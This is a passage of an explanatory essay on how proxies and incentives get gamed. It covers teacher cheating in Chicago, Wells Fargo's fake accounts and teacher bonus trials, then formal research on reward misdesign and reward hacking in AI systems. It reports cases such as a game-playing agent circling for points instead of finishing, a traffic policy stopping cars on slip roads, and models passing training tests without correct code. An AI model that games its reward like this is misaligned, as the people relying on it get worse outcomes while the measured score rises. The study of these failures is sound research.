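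They estimated that serious cheating happened in between 3.4 and 5.6 percent of classes each year on at least one of four tests, depending on the cutoff they used for each sign of cheating. This is probably too low. When they altered real answer sheets, correcting three answers in a row for a quarter of a class, their method caught only 4 percent of cases. Correcting six answers for half the class raised the detection rate to just under 60 percent. When they put unrelated pupils into imaginary classes, the method found no cheating.

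The estimate assumes that the two signs would have stayed weakly related in honest classes with very unusual answers. In spring 2002, the school district helped test the method by retesting more than 100 classes under controlled conditions. *Catching Cheating Teachers* reports that scores fell sharply in the classes Jacob and Levitt suspected. Classes with large gains but no other signs of cheating kept their gains, and so did classes chosen at random. This is strong evidence that the method detects cheating, and also evidence that many of the other large gains were at least not fabricated.

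Cheating increased with the incentive to cheat. After the 1996 reforms, it rose sharply in low-achieving classes, whose pupils and schools had the most to lose, but not in average or high-achieving classes.

### The dispute over Mississippi

NAEP was useful for checking scores in Kentucky and Texas because schools there had more reason to prepare pupils for the state tests than for NAEP. Researchers now disagree about gains on NAEP itself. Mississippi's fourth-graders ranked 49th in reading in 2013 and tied for eighth in 2024. National Education Policy Center reviewers describe a 2013 state law as covering teacher preparation, coaching and screening. The law also made third-graders repeat the year if they failed to meet a reading standard.

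Wainer, Grabovsky and Robinson (2026), in *On education miracles in general (and those in Mississippi in particular)*, argue that holding pupils back explains most of the gains. Weak readers who stay in third grade don't take the fourth-grade test, so the average rises even if nobody reads better. If scores follow a normal distribution and the lowest-scoring share p is missing, the average rises by

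φ(Φ⁻¹(p)) / (1 − p)

standard deviations. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share p of the area below it, and φ gives the height of the curve at that point.

Mississippi held back 9.6 percent of third-graders in 2018–19 and 7.2 percent in 2022–23. The formula converts these into rises of 0.19 and 0.15 standard deviations. Wainer and colleagues put the effect at 0.25 or more, noting that schools also hold pupils back in earlier grades. An effect of 0.25 would require about 13.5 percent of pupils to be missing.

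A larger problem is that pupils who repeat third grade still take the fourth-grade test later, as *Maybe Mississippi's reading 'miracle' isn't miraculous* notes. Suppose ten of every hundred third-graders repeat the year. In the policy's first year, the fourth grade is ten pupils short. After that, it loses ten pupils each year but gains the ten who repeated the year before. The formula therefore fits the first year much better than later ones.

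Repeating a year still affects the comparison with other states. Pupils who repeat are a year older when they take the test and have had an extra year of school. They may read better as a result, but a state that holds back more pupils will look better in a ranking of fourth-graders than in a ranking of ten-year-olds.

The other evidence is hard to interpret. Wainer and colleagues point out that Mississippi's eighth-graders tied for only 42nd in reading in 2024, but a rank in one year doesn't show whether they had improved. Skeptic's *The Mississippi Miracle* notes that Mississippi was the only state where the bottom 10 percent of fourth-grade readers improved between 2013 and 2024. Better teaching of weak readers would have this effect, but so would removing some of them from the test. According to a National Education Policy Center commentary, a review by Westall and Cummings found that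 third-grade retention is the decisive factor in score gains across states. Retention could produce those gains by helping pupils or only by changing who takes the test.

A 2026 study of a similar law by Jacob and Weiland found more direct evidence that extra support helps. Reading improved even in districts that held nobody back, according to the University of Michigan's Ford School. The law required extra support for every pupil who scored below the threshold, including those who moved up a grade.

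Retention probably accounts for some of Mississippi's rise, but Wainer and colleagues have not shown that it accounts for most. They would like an experiment that randomly assigns schools to extra funding, the promotion rule, both or neither. Without one, researchers could follow everyone who entered third grade in the same year and compare them with children of the same age elsewhere.

### Sales targets at Wells Fargo

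The American bank Wells Fargo judged its branches largely by how many current accounts, savings accounts, credit cards and other products they sold. In early 2012, a branch banker who averaged about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a $250 quarterly bonus, and one who averaged 13 could earn $800. The *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017), by the bank's independent directors, found that employees who broke the rules more often blamed sales pressure than bonuses. Some senior managers phoned their subordinates several times a day to check on sales.

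The number of accounts was a doubtful indicator from the start, since a customer can agree to open an account and never use it. After sales violations increased in 2002, the bank began to track the funding rate, the share of new accounts that received more than a trivial deposit. The rate fell from about 90 percent in 2005 to below 80 percent in 2012, as the sales goals became harder to meet. It rose again after the bank eased its goals and paid more attention to sales practices, and passed 95 percent by 2016. The timing suggests that pressure to sell made the number of accounts a worse indicator, though the bank changed several things at once.

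In 2010 the bank also tied the funding rate to pay. District managers whose rate fell below 85 percent risked losing part of their bonuses. The head of the Arizona region told one district manager to keep branches above a minimum of 87.5 percent, and reminded the manager of "the opportunity costs of 100% funded accounts".

Some employees also falsified the funding rate. They moved a customer's money into a new account, sometimes one the customer had not authorised, or deposited their own money and took it out again. The bank called this simulated funding. The federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau identified 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorised and that employees may have funded this way.

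The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *One Take on the Report of the Independent Directors of Wells Fargo* (2017) says that the bank paid $185 million in penalties for opening about 1.5 million deposit accounts and issuing 565,000 credit cards without consent. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's wording is more cautious. Consultants had found the deposit accounts by searching for suspicious transfers, so customers may have authorized some of them.

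Executives had early warnings. In 2004 an internal investigator reported that cases of employees gaming the sales figures had grown from 63 in 2000 to a projected 680. That year Carrie Tolstedt, who headed the retail bank during the scandal, wrote that a bank that paid staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble". The directors concluded that she did not follow her own advice. In September 2016 the bank announced that it would end product sales goals in its branches.

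The directors were investigating a bank they oversaw, and American Banker's *Report that cleared Wells Fargo board of misconduct gets a second look* describes later scrutiny of their conclusions about the board. This gives less reason to doubt their description of the branches, much of which rests on account data that an outside firm analysed.

### Surrogation

Employees who faked deposits knew that a funded account did not mean a willing customer. People can also stop noticing such differences and treat a measure as if it were the thing it represents, a tendency called surrogation. For example, a manager whose job is to improve customer satisfaction may come to believe that the survey score is customer satisfaction.

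The accounting researchers Willie Choi, Gary Hecht and Bill Tayler coined the term "surrogation". In *Lost in Translation* (2012), they tested whether incentive pay makes it worse, using experiments in which participants acted as managers carrying out a company's strategy. Paying participants on a single measure of the strategy increased surrogation, and paying them on several measures of it reduced surrogation. In a later experiment, people who had helped to choose the strategy were less prone to surrogation. These were short exercises about imaginary companies, so they are better evidence that surrogation exists than of how much it costs real companies.

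Surrogation and gaming can produce the same behaviour until the incentives change. If the council stops paying for passes, a tutor who rehearses old questions only for the money will stop rehearsing them, but one who has come to think of mathematics as whatever is on the test will carry on. Surrogation can also affect whoever wrote the reward. A councillor who has spent ten years reading tables of pass rates may believe that they show how much mathematics pupils know, and see no reason to check.

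Something like this may have happened at the top of Wells Fargo. According to the bank's directors, the chief executive, John Stumpf, was slow to question the sales model partly because he relied on decades of success at selling customers additional products. But they also describe him as an optimist who admired Tolstedt, and either his optimism or his admiration could explain the delay without surrogation.

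### What an audit measure needs

A flawed measure can still carry information. Costs did help to find sick patients, and the randomly chosen classes in Chicago kept their gains when retested. But a measure that is informative about one question may mislead about another. If rehearsal adds ten marks to every school's average, the scores still rank the schools correctly but exaggerate how much each has improved. A strong correlation between schools' results on high-stakes and low-stakes tests is therefore good evidence for the ranking but weak evidence about the size of the gains.

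To check what a rewarded measure still shows, evaluators need an audit measure, a second indicator of the same construct without the suspected fault. For a school test, the audit questions have to differ from those that teachers could rehearse with pupils. The Chicago retest exposed altered answer sheets well because teachers had no chance to interfere. But it used the same kind of exam, so pupils who had been drilled on that exam would have done well again. If an audit test differs too much, as the Illinois state test perhaps did, a gap between the results may only mean that the tests cover different skills. Developers keep some coding tests out of a language model's training for a similar reason, since models can learn to pass the tests they train on without writing correct code.

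People being evaluated should gain nothing by changing the audit result. At Wells Fargo, the funding rate became less trustworthy as an audit of sales once managers' pay depended on it. Ho and Polikoff call even NAEP "low-stakes, but not no-stakes", because politicians care about their state's ranking. However, pupils may not try as hard on a test that doesn't matter to them.

The audit also has to cover the same people as the original measure, including any who have changed grade or moved into special education. It should begin before the rewards do, so that an existing gap between the two measures isn't attributed to them. It helps to include some randomly chosen cases. If Chicago had retested only suspected classes, a general drop in effort on the retest could have looked like proof of cheating.

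The council could give a random sample of pupils an unfamiliar test, marked by outsiders, before the contract starts and again a year later. Suppose the pass rate rises from 50 to 70 percent on the contract's test and from 48 to 55 percent on the unfamiliar one. About 7 of the 20 points gained have carried over to unfamiliar questions. The other 13 may come from rehearsal, altered answer sheets or pupils not trying on the unfamiliar test. To find out which, the council would have to inspect the answer sheets and talk to the pupils.

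## Trade-offs: how much of one good is given up for another

The council's contract also left open what pupils may give up for a pass. It pays £300 for each pass and deducts nothing for missed music lessons, so a tutor who takes a pupil out of fifty lessons to gain one pass still earns the full £300. Suppose the council adds a deduction of £10 per missed lesson. Tutors who care only about their pay will then give up as many as 30 lessons for a pass, since 30 × £10 = £300. If the councillors think no pass is worth more than five lessons, the deduction should be £60 per lesson.

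The £300 and the £10 are weights, the amounts a reward attaches to one unit of each thing it counts. Any two weights imply a rate of exchange, whether or not anyone has worked it out. Anything the reward leaves out has a weight of zero, so an optimiser loses no reward by giving up any amount of it for the smallest gain in something that counts. AI researchers sometimes call it misweighting when a reward includes the right things in the wrong proportions.

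A councillor might well notice that £10 is too little for a music lesson, because people know roughly what £10 buys. Such a mistake is harder to notice when the reward is in points.

### Indifference points in driving rewards

Suppose an engineer training a self-driving car gives it one point per kilometre and takes away 1,000 points for a crash. A car that crashes once every 1,000 kilometres then scores zero on average, the same as a parked car, so that crash rate is the reward's indifference point. A car that crashes once every 2,000 kilometres nets 1,000 points over that distance, so the reward favours driving over parking even though the crash penalty looks severe next to one point per kilometre.

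Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, turned this calculation into a test for any reward. The tester picks a safe default, a gamble that succeeds and the same gamble when it fails. For driving, these are a parked car, a completed trip and a trip that ends in a crash halfway. If G is the total reward for each outcome, the indifference point is the probability of success p that solves

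G(parked) = p × G(completed) + (1 − p) × G(crash).

With the engineer's reward, a 10-kilometre trip scores 10 if the car completes it and 5 − 1,000 = −995 if it crashes. The expected reward is zero when the probability of completing the trip is p = 0.99005, or 99.5 completed trips for every crash. Including the 5 kilometres driven before the crash, the car travels 1,000 kilometres per crash. The tester can then ask whether the people affected would accept that much risk.

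Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for driving and studied ten of them in detail. Nine of the ten gave enough information to compare the score for crashing halfway through a trip with the score for staying parked. In seven of those nine, crashing scored higher. This happens when the crash penalty is smaller than the reward for half a trip. For example, if a car earns one point per kilometre and loses 4 for a crash, crashing halfway through a 10-kilometre trip leaves it with one point, compared with zero for staying parked.

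Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored better than parking for a car that crashed about 2,000 times as often as a drunk American aged 16 or 17. Knox and colleagues estimated that driver's crash rate by multiplying the rate for the age group by 37 to allow for alcohol.

One of the nine papers used a racing video game, so real road safety is the wrong standard for it. The human crash figures are also rough, because they include only police-recorded crashes. The test examines only the reward, so it doesn't establish how often the trained programs crashed.

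Engineers have a reason to keep the crash penalty low early in training. A program that has barely begun to learn crashes constantly, and if the penalty for each crash is large, it may learn never to move. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its proper value as the driving improves, or starting with a program that already drives fairly well. The problem therefore doesn't justify a low penalty in the final reward.

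### Other checks, and tuning by trial and error

In at least 13 of the 19 papers, the reward function covered driving habits as well as results, for example with a penalty for changing lanes or a bonus for staying in the middle of the lane. These shaping rewards are meant to speed up learning but can backfire, since a penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably.

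A penalty for using fuel is reasonable, even though a car sometimes has to accelerate out of danger, because fuel is a real cost. If the weights are right, a program will give up safety to save fuel only when the trade is worth making, which will be almost never. Staying in the middle of a lane, however, has no value apart from the results it usually brings, so there is no correct rate at which to trade it against safety. Knox and colleagues advise designers to keep shaping rewards separate from the true reward and to use methods that provably leave the best policy unchanged.

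They also look for anything a reward omits, such as passengers' comfort, or counts twice. If a reward penalises both collisions and repair bills, it counts damage to the car twice and injuries to people once, so it penalises a dent more heavily relative to an injury than the designer intended. A designer can find loopholes by taking a recorded drive that contains something undesirable, correcting only that part, and scoring both versions. If the original scores higher, the reward encourages the fault.

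Knox and colleagues also check how designers chose the weights. Eight research teams described their process, and all eight had used trial and error. They trained a program, watched it drive, adjusted the reward and repeated this until they were satisfied. This may be why nobody noticed that some of the rewards favoured crashing over parking. The weights only had to produce acceptable driving from one program after one amount of training, and Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final version for longer.

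In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) confirmed through computer experiments that designers can overfit a reward to a learning algorithm and its settings. Such a reward suits that algorithm and those settings but may work badly with others. They then observed experts designing rewards under controlled conditions and found overfitting there too. Booth and colleagues explain that experts have a reason to adjust rewards by trial and error, because the true measure of a task is often 1 for success and 0 for anything else, and it is hard for a program to learn from a reward that is nearly always zero.

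The experts typically judged each action in each situation on its own. A learning algorithm maximises the total reward, so a list of sensible judgements can add up to a bad reward. Suppose an expert gives a car one point for each second in the correct lane, which is good driving, and ten points for arriving. A trip of 60 seconds earns 70 points, while the same trip at half the speed earns 130. The program will learn to drive slowly, even though the expert never decided that a slower trip was worth 60 more points.

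### Dividing forty hours between two tasks

An engineer who notices a bad weight can change it, but employers often can't make the same correction because they have no way to measure one of the things they want. Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991) sets out the standard economic model of this problem, in which an employee divides effort among several tasks and the employer can measure only some of them.

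Suppose a tutor has 40 hours a week. She spends x hours on basic skills, which a test can measure, and y hours on curiosity and reasoning, which it can't. The value of her work is √x + √y, so each further hour on the same thing adds less than the one before. An even split is best and is worth √20 + √20, or about 8.9. Spending all 40 hours on basic skills is worth √40, or about 6.3.

If the council pays a bonus for basic skills but not for reasoning, a tutor who cares only about pay and finds both kinds of work equally tiring will spend all her time on basic skills, even if the bonus is tiny. A larger bonus might persuade her to work longer, but she would need to spend 80 hours a week on basic skills alone to get back to 8.9.

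With a flat wage, the tutor earns the same however she divides her time, so the outcome depends on what she does when she is indifferent. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people don't mind working up to a certain point, and that up to that point an indifferent employee does what the employer wants. Under these assumptions, the tutor splits her time evenly, and the flat wage gives a better result than the bonus (8.9 compared with 6.3).

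The result depends heavily on this assumption. A tutor on a flat wage who prefers reasoning and spends all 40 hours on it produces a value of only 6.3, the same as with the bonus. A tutor who divides her time evenly but works only 20 hours also produces 6.3. If she works 15 hours, the value falls to about 5.5, and the bonus is better if it would get her to work the full 40.

Holmstrom and Milgrom model a builder who renovates a house. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not whether he is careful and courteous. They assume that the job is worthless if the builder shows no care or courtesy at all, and prove that the best contract of the usual linear form is then a flat fee, with no bonus for punctuality. They suggest that this explains why home renovation contracts seldom reward finishing on time, although delays are common and very disruptive.

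In less extreme cases, some bonus is worthwhile. Let v_x and v_y be the value of an extra hour on the measured and unmeasured tasks, and let d be the number of unmeasured hours that each extra measured hour displaces. If the employee does some unmeasured work without being paid extra for it, and risk is not a concern, the best bonus per measured hour is

b = v_x − d × v_y.

If an hour of basic skills is worth £10 and displaces half an hour of reasoning worth £12 an hour, the bonus should be £4, because £6 of reasoning is lost. In the 40-hour example, each hour spent on one task displaces an hour of the other, and at the even split both are worth the same, so the bonus should be zero. If work on basic skills made it easier to teach reasoning, the bonus should exceed £10. An employer therefore can't choose the right bonus for one task without knowing what else the employee does. When luck affects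 the measurements and the employee dislikes risk, the best bonus is usually smaller.

This may help to explain why managers of company-owned fast-food restaurants typically get no explicit bonus for sales or profit, while franchisees pay royalties of at most 10 percent of sales and keep the rest. Franchisees already have a reason to look after the restaurant's long-term value, which is hard to measure, but a manager with a large sales bonus might neglect it. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest splitting jobs, so that one person does the measurable tasks for a bonus and another does the rest for a flat wage. An employer who can judge the unmeasured work well enough to reward it may not need to withhold bonuses or split jobs.

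### The angle between what is paid for and what is valued

A measure can also respond to the wrong activities. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes performance measures by their distortion and their risk, which comes from influences outside the employee's control. Baker measures how well pay matches value by the angle between two vectors, one showing how much each activity adds to what the employer values and the other showing how much it adds to what the employer pays for.

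Suppose a unit of effort spent teaching mathematics adds 1 to what pupils know and 1 to their marks, while a unit spent rehearsing old questions adds r to their marks but nothing to what they know. The value arrow is (1, 0) and the pay arrow is (1, r). The cosine of the angle between them is 1/√(1 + r²).

In a simple version of the model, the cost of each activity rises with the square of the effort put into it, and luck plays no part. With the best possible bonus, the combined net benefit to the employer and employee is then the greatest possible net benefit multiplied by the square of the cosine.

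| Marks from a unit of rehearsal (r) | Angle | Share of the greatest possible benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0° | 100% |
| 0.2 | 11° | 96% |
| 1 | 45° | 50% |
| 3 | 72° | 10% |

If the council used new questions each year and this cut r from 1 to 0.2, the best bonus would achieve almost twice as much. Making every mark worth ten points instead of one would make no difference. The arrow would get longer but point the same way, and the council could offset the extra length by dividing the bonus by ten.

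This version of the model favours bonuses more than the 40-hour example does, because it assumes that nobody works without a bonus and that effort on one activity doesn't make the other more tiring. Under these assumptions, some bonus is worth paying whenever the angle is below 90 degrees. In the 40-hour example, the tutor already divides those hours well for a flat wage, so a bonus can do more harm.

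### Teacher bonuses in Kenya and India

Whether giving teachers a bonus for test scores helps pupils should therefore depend on how hard the teachers already work and how closely the test matches what pupils ought to learn. Two randomised trials in places where teachers were often absent reached different results.

| | Kenya | India |
|---|---|---|
| Schools | 50 with prizes, 50 without | 200 with bonuses, 100 without |
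| Reward | Goods such as suits and tea sets for the teachers of 24 schools, based on the whole school's scores | Cash in proportion to the average gain of a school's or a teacher's pupils |
| Effect on rewarded tests in the second year | 0.14 standard deviations | 0.27 in mathematics, 0.17 in language |
| Effect on unrewarded tests in the second year | −0.02 | 0.11 in science, 0.18 in social studies |
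| Teacher attendance | No significant change | No significant change |

Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) studied the Kenyan programme, which a Dutch charity ran in 1998 and 1999. The prizes were worth between 21 and 43 percent of a typical teacher's monthly salary. Schools could win by scoring high on the government's district exams or by improving on their earlier scores. To discourage teachers from letting pupils drop out, the charity gave very low marks to any enrolled pupil who missed the exam.

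Those marks created an exchange rate between exam attendance and exam scores that the charity probably hadn't considered. A missing pupil counted as scoring 15 out of 100 in six subjects and 0 in English, or about 13 on average, while pupils who took the exams averaged 38. Getting one average pupil to sit the exams added about 25 marks per subject to the school's total, as much as raising 25 other pupils' scores by one mark in every subject. Many pupils had missed the exams because their families would have had to pay a fee of about $2.

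In the second year, the share of pupils who took the exams was 7 percentage points higher in the prize schools, but pupils dropped out just as often as in the other schools. Glewwe and colleagues attribute about two thirds of the improvement, as measured by the prize formula, to the extra exam-takers and one third to higher scores. The improvement disappeared when the prizes ended.

Some of the higher scores also seem to have come from exam technique. Teachers in the prize schools held more preparation sessions, where they told pupils never to leave a multiple-choice question blank. Pupils then did better on hard multiple-choice questions but not significantly better on fill-in questions, which made up most of the unrewarded test in the second year.

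This improvement is narrow, but it doesn't quite fit the 40-hour example, where the bonus takes time away from unmeasured work. With or without the prizes, the Kenyan teachers missed about a fifth of school days and set about the same amount of homework. Glewwe and colleagues found no harm to broader learning. The teachers apparently added exam preparation to what they were already doing.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, ran the Indian trial in rural primary schools in the state of Andhra Pradesh. In the first year, each teacher received 500 rupees for every percentage point that pupils' average scores rose above a threshold of 5 points. A 12-point rise earned 3,500 rupees, a little under half a month's salary. The trial dropped this threshold in the second year. Half of the bonus schools based the payment on the scores of each teacher's own pupils, and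 the other half based it on the scores of the whole school.

Muralidharan and Sundararaman had thought bonuses were more likely to work in India than the multitask model might suggest. A quarter of Indian primary teachers were absent on any given day and fewer than half were teaching, so there was little good work for a bonus to displace. They also thought that preparing for exams in India might be nearly as useful as ordinary good teaching, which in Baker's terms means a small angle.

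The gains in India look broader than those in Kenya. Pupils in the bonus schools did better on questions that had not appeared in earlier tests and on questions that tested familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways. They also did better in science and social studies, for which teachers earned no bonus. Their progress in mathematics and language accounted for nearly all of this improvement, so the rewarded work seems to have helped with the unrewarded subjects, as when better reading helps a child learn from a science book.

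As in Kenya, the teachers did not come to school more often. But when interviewers asked what they had done differently that year, 30 percent in the bonus schools mentioned practice tests, compared with 14 percent in the other schools, and 16 percent mentioned classes outside school hours, compared with 5 percent. These are the teachers' own reports, though the pupils of teachers who mentioned these activities did tend to improve more. Another 200 schools received either an extra teacher or a cash grant, which cost more than the bonuses but raised scores less, by 0.09 standard deviations compared with 0.22.

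The design of the rewards may explain why the two trials differed. Idle teachers can't explain it, since absence was nearly as common in Kenya as in India. Kenyan teachers could improve their chances of a prize by getting more pupils to sit the exam, and almost all the government exams were multiple-choice. In India, outside teams tested the pupils at school, and most questions were not multiple-choice. Paying teachers individually may also have mattered. After two years, the Indian schools that paid each teacher separately had gained 0.28 standard deviations and those that shared the bonus had gained 0.15, close to the Kenyan figure for rewarded exams.

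The trials' results may also differ less than they seem to. The Kenyan estimate for unrewarded tests is imprecise, with a margin of error from about −0.14 to 0.11, so it barely rules out a gain as large as India's in science. The difference between the rewarded and unrewarded exams in Kenya was not statistically significant either. Glewwe and colleagues point out that some of the unrewarded questions in India were multiple-choice, so exam technique could have contributed to the gains there as well.

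These two results may not apply where teachers already work hard. Muralidharan and Sundararaman cite two American trials, in New York and Tennessee, in which performance pay had no effect on what pupils learned.

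## When optimising a proxy lowers the intended objective

Optimising a proxy can help or harm the intended objective. In the Indian trial, bonuses for test scores also raised what pupils learned in subjects that carried no bonus. In CoastRunners, a program trained to maximise the game's score circled a lagoon instead of finishing the race. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out mathematically when optimising a proxy does harm. Their answers differ mainly in what they compare the result with and how much optimisation they assume.

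### Hackable pairs of rewards

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, call a true reward and a proxy hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy and lower the true reward. Let J₁(π) be the average total that policy π earns under the true reward, and J₂(π) the total it earns under the proxy. The pair is hackable if the agent has two policies, π and π′, such that

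J₁(π) > J₁(π′) and J₂(π) < J₂(π′).

Suppose one of the council's tutors can hand out worksheets, rehearse old questions or teach methods.

| | Worksheets | Rehearsal | Methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the council | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pay under contract A | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Pay under contract B | 1 | 2 | 2 |

Contract A is hackable, because a tutor who switches from methods to rehearsal earns more while the council gets less. Contract B is not hackable, because no switch between these three policies raises the tutor's pay while lowering the value of her work. However, it gives her no reason to choose methods over rehearsal.

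Now suppose the tutor can also choose at random, drawing lots in September with a 45 percent chance of worksheets all year and a 55 percent chance of methods. On average, this lottery is worth 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 3 = 2.10 to the council and pays her 0.45 × 1 + 0.55 × 2 = 1.55 under contract B. Rehearsal is worth 2 to the council and pays her 2. Contract B is therefore hackable after all, because a tutor who switches from the lottery to rehearsal earns more and delivers less.

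To prevent this, the council would have to set the reward for rehearsal exactly halfway between those for worksheets and methods, as in its own values, for example with rewards of 1, 1.5 and 2. Skalse and colleagues generalise this reasoning. Any policy is worth as much as some lottery between the best policy and the worst one. If the proxy and the true reward equate a policy with lotteries at different odds, then a lottery with odds in between ranks above the policy under one reward and below it under the other. An unhackable proxy must therefore rank all policies exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards gives every policy the same total.

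This argument works only if policies can remember the result of a draw. Many programs use policies that depend only on the current situation, so they would in effect have to draw lots again at every step. Skalse and colleagues prove that the conclusion still holds for any set that contains some policy together with every slight variation in its action probabilities. Examples include the set of all policies that depend only on the current situation, the set of those that come close to the highest possible reward, and the set of those that nearly always take the same action in a given situation. The theorem therefore still applies if a designer assumes that training will produce a good policy or a nearly predictable one.

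A proxy and a true reward can more easily be unhackable when the list of policies is finite. In one of the paper's examples, a robot can clean any combination of three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy gives the robot 1 each for the attic and the bedroom and nothing for the kitchen, the pair is unhackable. If it gives 1 for the attic alone, the pair is hackable, because cleaning the attic scores higher than cleaning both of the other rooms but is worth less to the owner. As a rough rule, a pair is unhackable only if everything the proxy leaves out is worth no more in total than any single thing it includes.

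Skalse and colleagues prove that for any finite list of policies, there is an unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) found that the proof also requires that the policies not all lie on a straight line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each situation. On a line, any reward that isn't constant rises in one direction or the other, so it ranks the policies either as the true reward does or in reverse.

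Almost every proxy is hackable when the agent can choose freely among policies, so the label does little to separate dangerous proxies from useful ones. A proxy counts as hackable if some change of policy would raise the proxy reward and lower the true reward, even if no optimiser would make that change. The definition also counts policies that no one would worry about. If a robot learning to wash dishes could in principle solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, the existence of that policy alone would make its reward hackable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) similarly distinguishes the largest gap between proxy and true reward in a class of policies from the gap that a particular optimiser reaches, which also depends on how it searches and for how long.

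Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition may be too strict, and suggest that later work should weight each bad switch between policies by the chance that training would lead to it. They still conclude that a reward covering only one small job will be hackable if the true reward includes other things people care about, so safety has to come from limiting the policies or the optimisation.

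### Doing worse than a reference policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, wanted a definition that a reasonable proxy could pass. They begin with a base policy, which is the behaviour a designer has in mind when choosing the proxy, such as ordinary human driving. Their definition has two parts:

- A reward counts as a proxy if it has a positive correlation, r, with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy visits.
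- Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy.

The correlation requirement excludes rewards that were never sensible, such as one that trains a program to do the opposite of what its developer wants. Optimising that reward lowers the true reward, but not because a good proxy failed. The comparison with the base policy sets a threshold, so a merely mediocre result does not count as hacking.

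Contract A shows how much this definition differs from the earlier one. A tutor who maximises her pay under the contract rehearses old questions, which is worth 2 to the council. This counts as hacking if tutors used to teach methods, worth 3, but not if they used to hand out worksheets, worth 1, because the council is then better off. A council deciding whether to adopt the contract is right to compare it with what tutors did before, but if that base policy was very poor, almost any outcome will look acceptable.

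Laidlaw and colleagues tested the definition in five simulated settings. In each, the proxy correlated with the true reward under the base policy, and training on the proxy alone greatly reduced the true reward. They then repeated the training with a penalty for moving away from the base policy. Higher numbers are better, and values can't be compared between rows.

| Setting | Base policy | Proxy alone | Proxy with penalty |
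|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic restrictions | −12.26 | −29.57 | −11.17 |
| Insulin doses (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −47.6 |
| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.94 |
| Watering tomatoes in a grid | 5.86 | 2.35 | 9.17 |

The penalised results use the best penalty strength tried, which a designer who can't observe the true reward would have to guess. For the language model, the "true" reward was itself a larger and more robust reward model.

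They also proved a bound that helps to explain why the penalty works. Measure gains in standard deviations under the base policy, and let D be the square root of the chi-squared divergence, which grows as the new policy reaches situations and actions more often than the base policy did. Then

gain in true reward ≥ (1/r) × (gain in proxy − √(1 − r²) × D).

On the base policy's behaviour, the proxy is the true reward multiplied by r, plus an unrelated error multiplied by √(1 − r²). A policy at distance D can gain at most D from the error, so any proxy gain beyond that must come from the true reward.

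Suppose r is 0.8, so that √(1 − r²) is 0.6. A policy that stays close to the base policy, with D = 0.5, and gains 0.45 on the proxy must gain at least (0.45 − 0.30)/0.8, or about 0.19, in true reward. A policy that moves much further away, with D = 3, and gains 1.5 on the proxy could lose as much as 0.375 in true reward. If the new policy does something the base policy never does, D is infinite and the bound places no limit on the loss.

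That is roughly what goes wrong in the traffic setting, where the program raises average speed by stopping cars on a motorway's slip roads. Among human drivers, higher speeds go with shorter journeys. But human drivers hardly ever stop on a slip road indefinitely, so their driving gives almost no evidence of how speed and journey time are related when cars are held there.

### Attributes that compete for resources

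A good correlation can also break down because the proxy leaves something out. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that a person values, where more of each is better but limited resources prevent them all from increasing together. A robot receives a proxy that depends on only some of these attributes and keeps improving it indefinitely.

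Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and adds the four together. Users' attention is limited, which the model represents by requiring that the squares of the four numbers add up to no more than 100. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can fall below zero. With an invented starting point, optimisation might go like this:

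| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the system has unused resources and too little revenue, so optimising the proxy benefits the designer. Beyond the halfway point, each further unit of revenue and engagement uses up more than a unit of the other things the designer values. The system continues because the proxy is still rising.

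Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation of the proxy converges, every attribute the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the robot could raise its score by reducing that attribute slightly further.

This does not always leave the designer worse off. If the four attributes had started at 2, 2, 3 and 3, for a total of 10, the same end point would have been an improvement. The theorem needs two further conditions to show that losses can be unlimited. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is impossible or undesirable, which generally holds when each attribute brings diminishing benefit for the resources it uses. The second is that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. Then, for any level of value the designer names, a low enough minimum guarantees that complete optimisation ends at or below that level. This holds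 regardless of where the world starts, which attributes the designer leaves out or which algorithm the robot uses.

How worrying this is depends on what the proxy leaves out. Attendance at music lessons cannot fall below zero, which limits how much the council can lose there, but a policy that neglects people's health could do far more damage. The model also assumes that once resources are fully used, more of one thing means less of another, whereas in the Indian trial the rewarded work seems to have helped with the unrewarded subjects. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that harm is no longer guaranteed if the robot can hold the omitted attributes constant, or if people revise the proxy as they go.

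### Nine proxies in four simulations

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) tested experimentally what happens when programs are trained on faulty proxies. They wrote nine such proxies for four simulated environments and scored the trained programs with a true reward that was not used in training.

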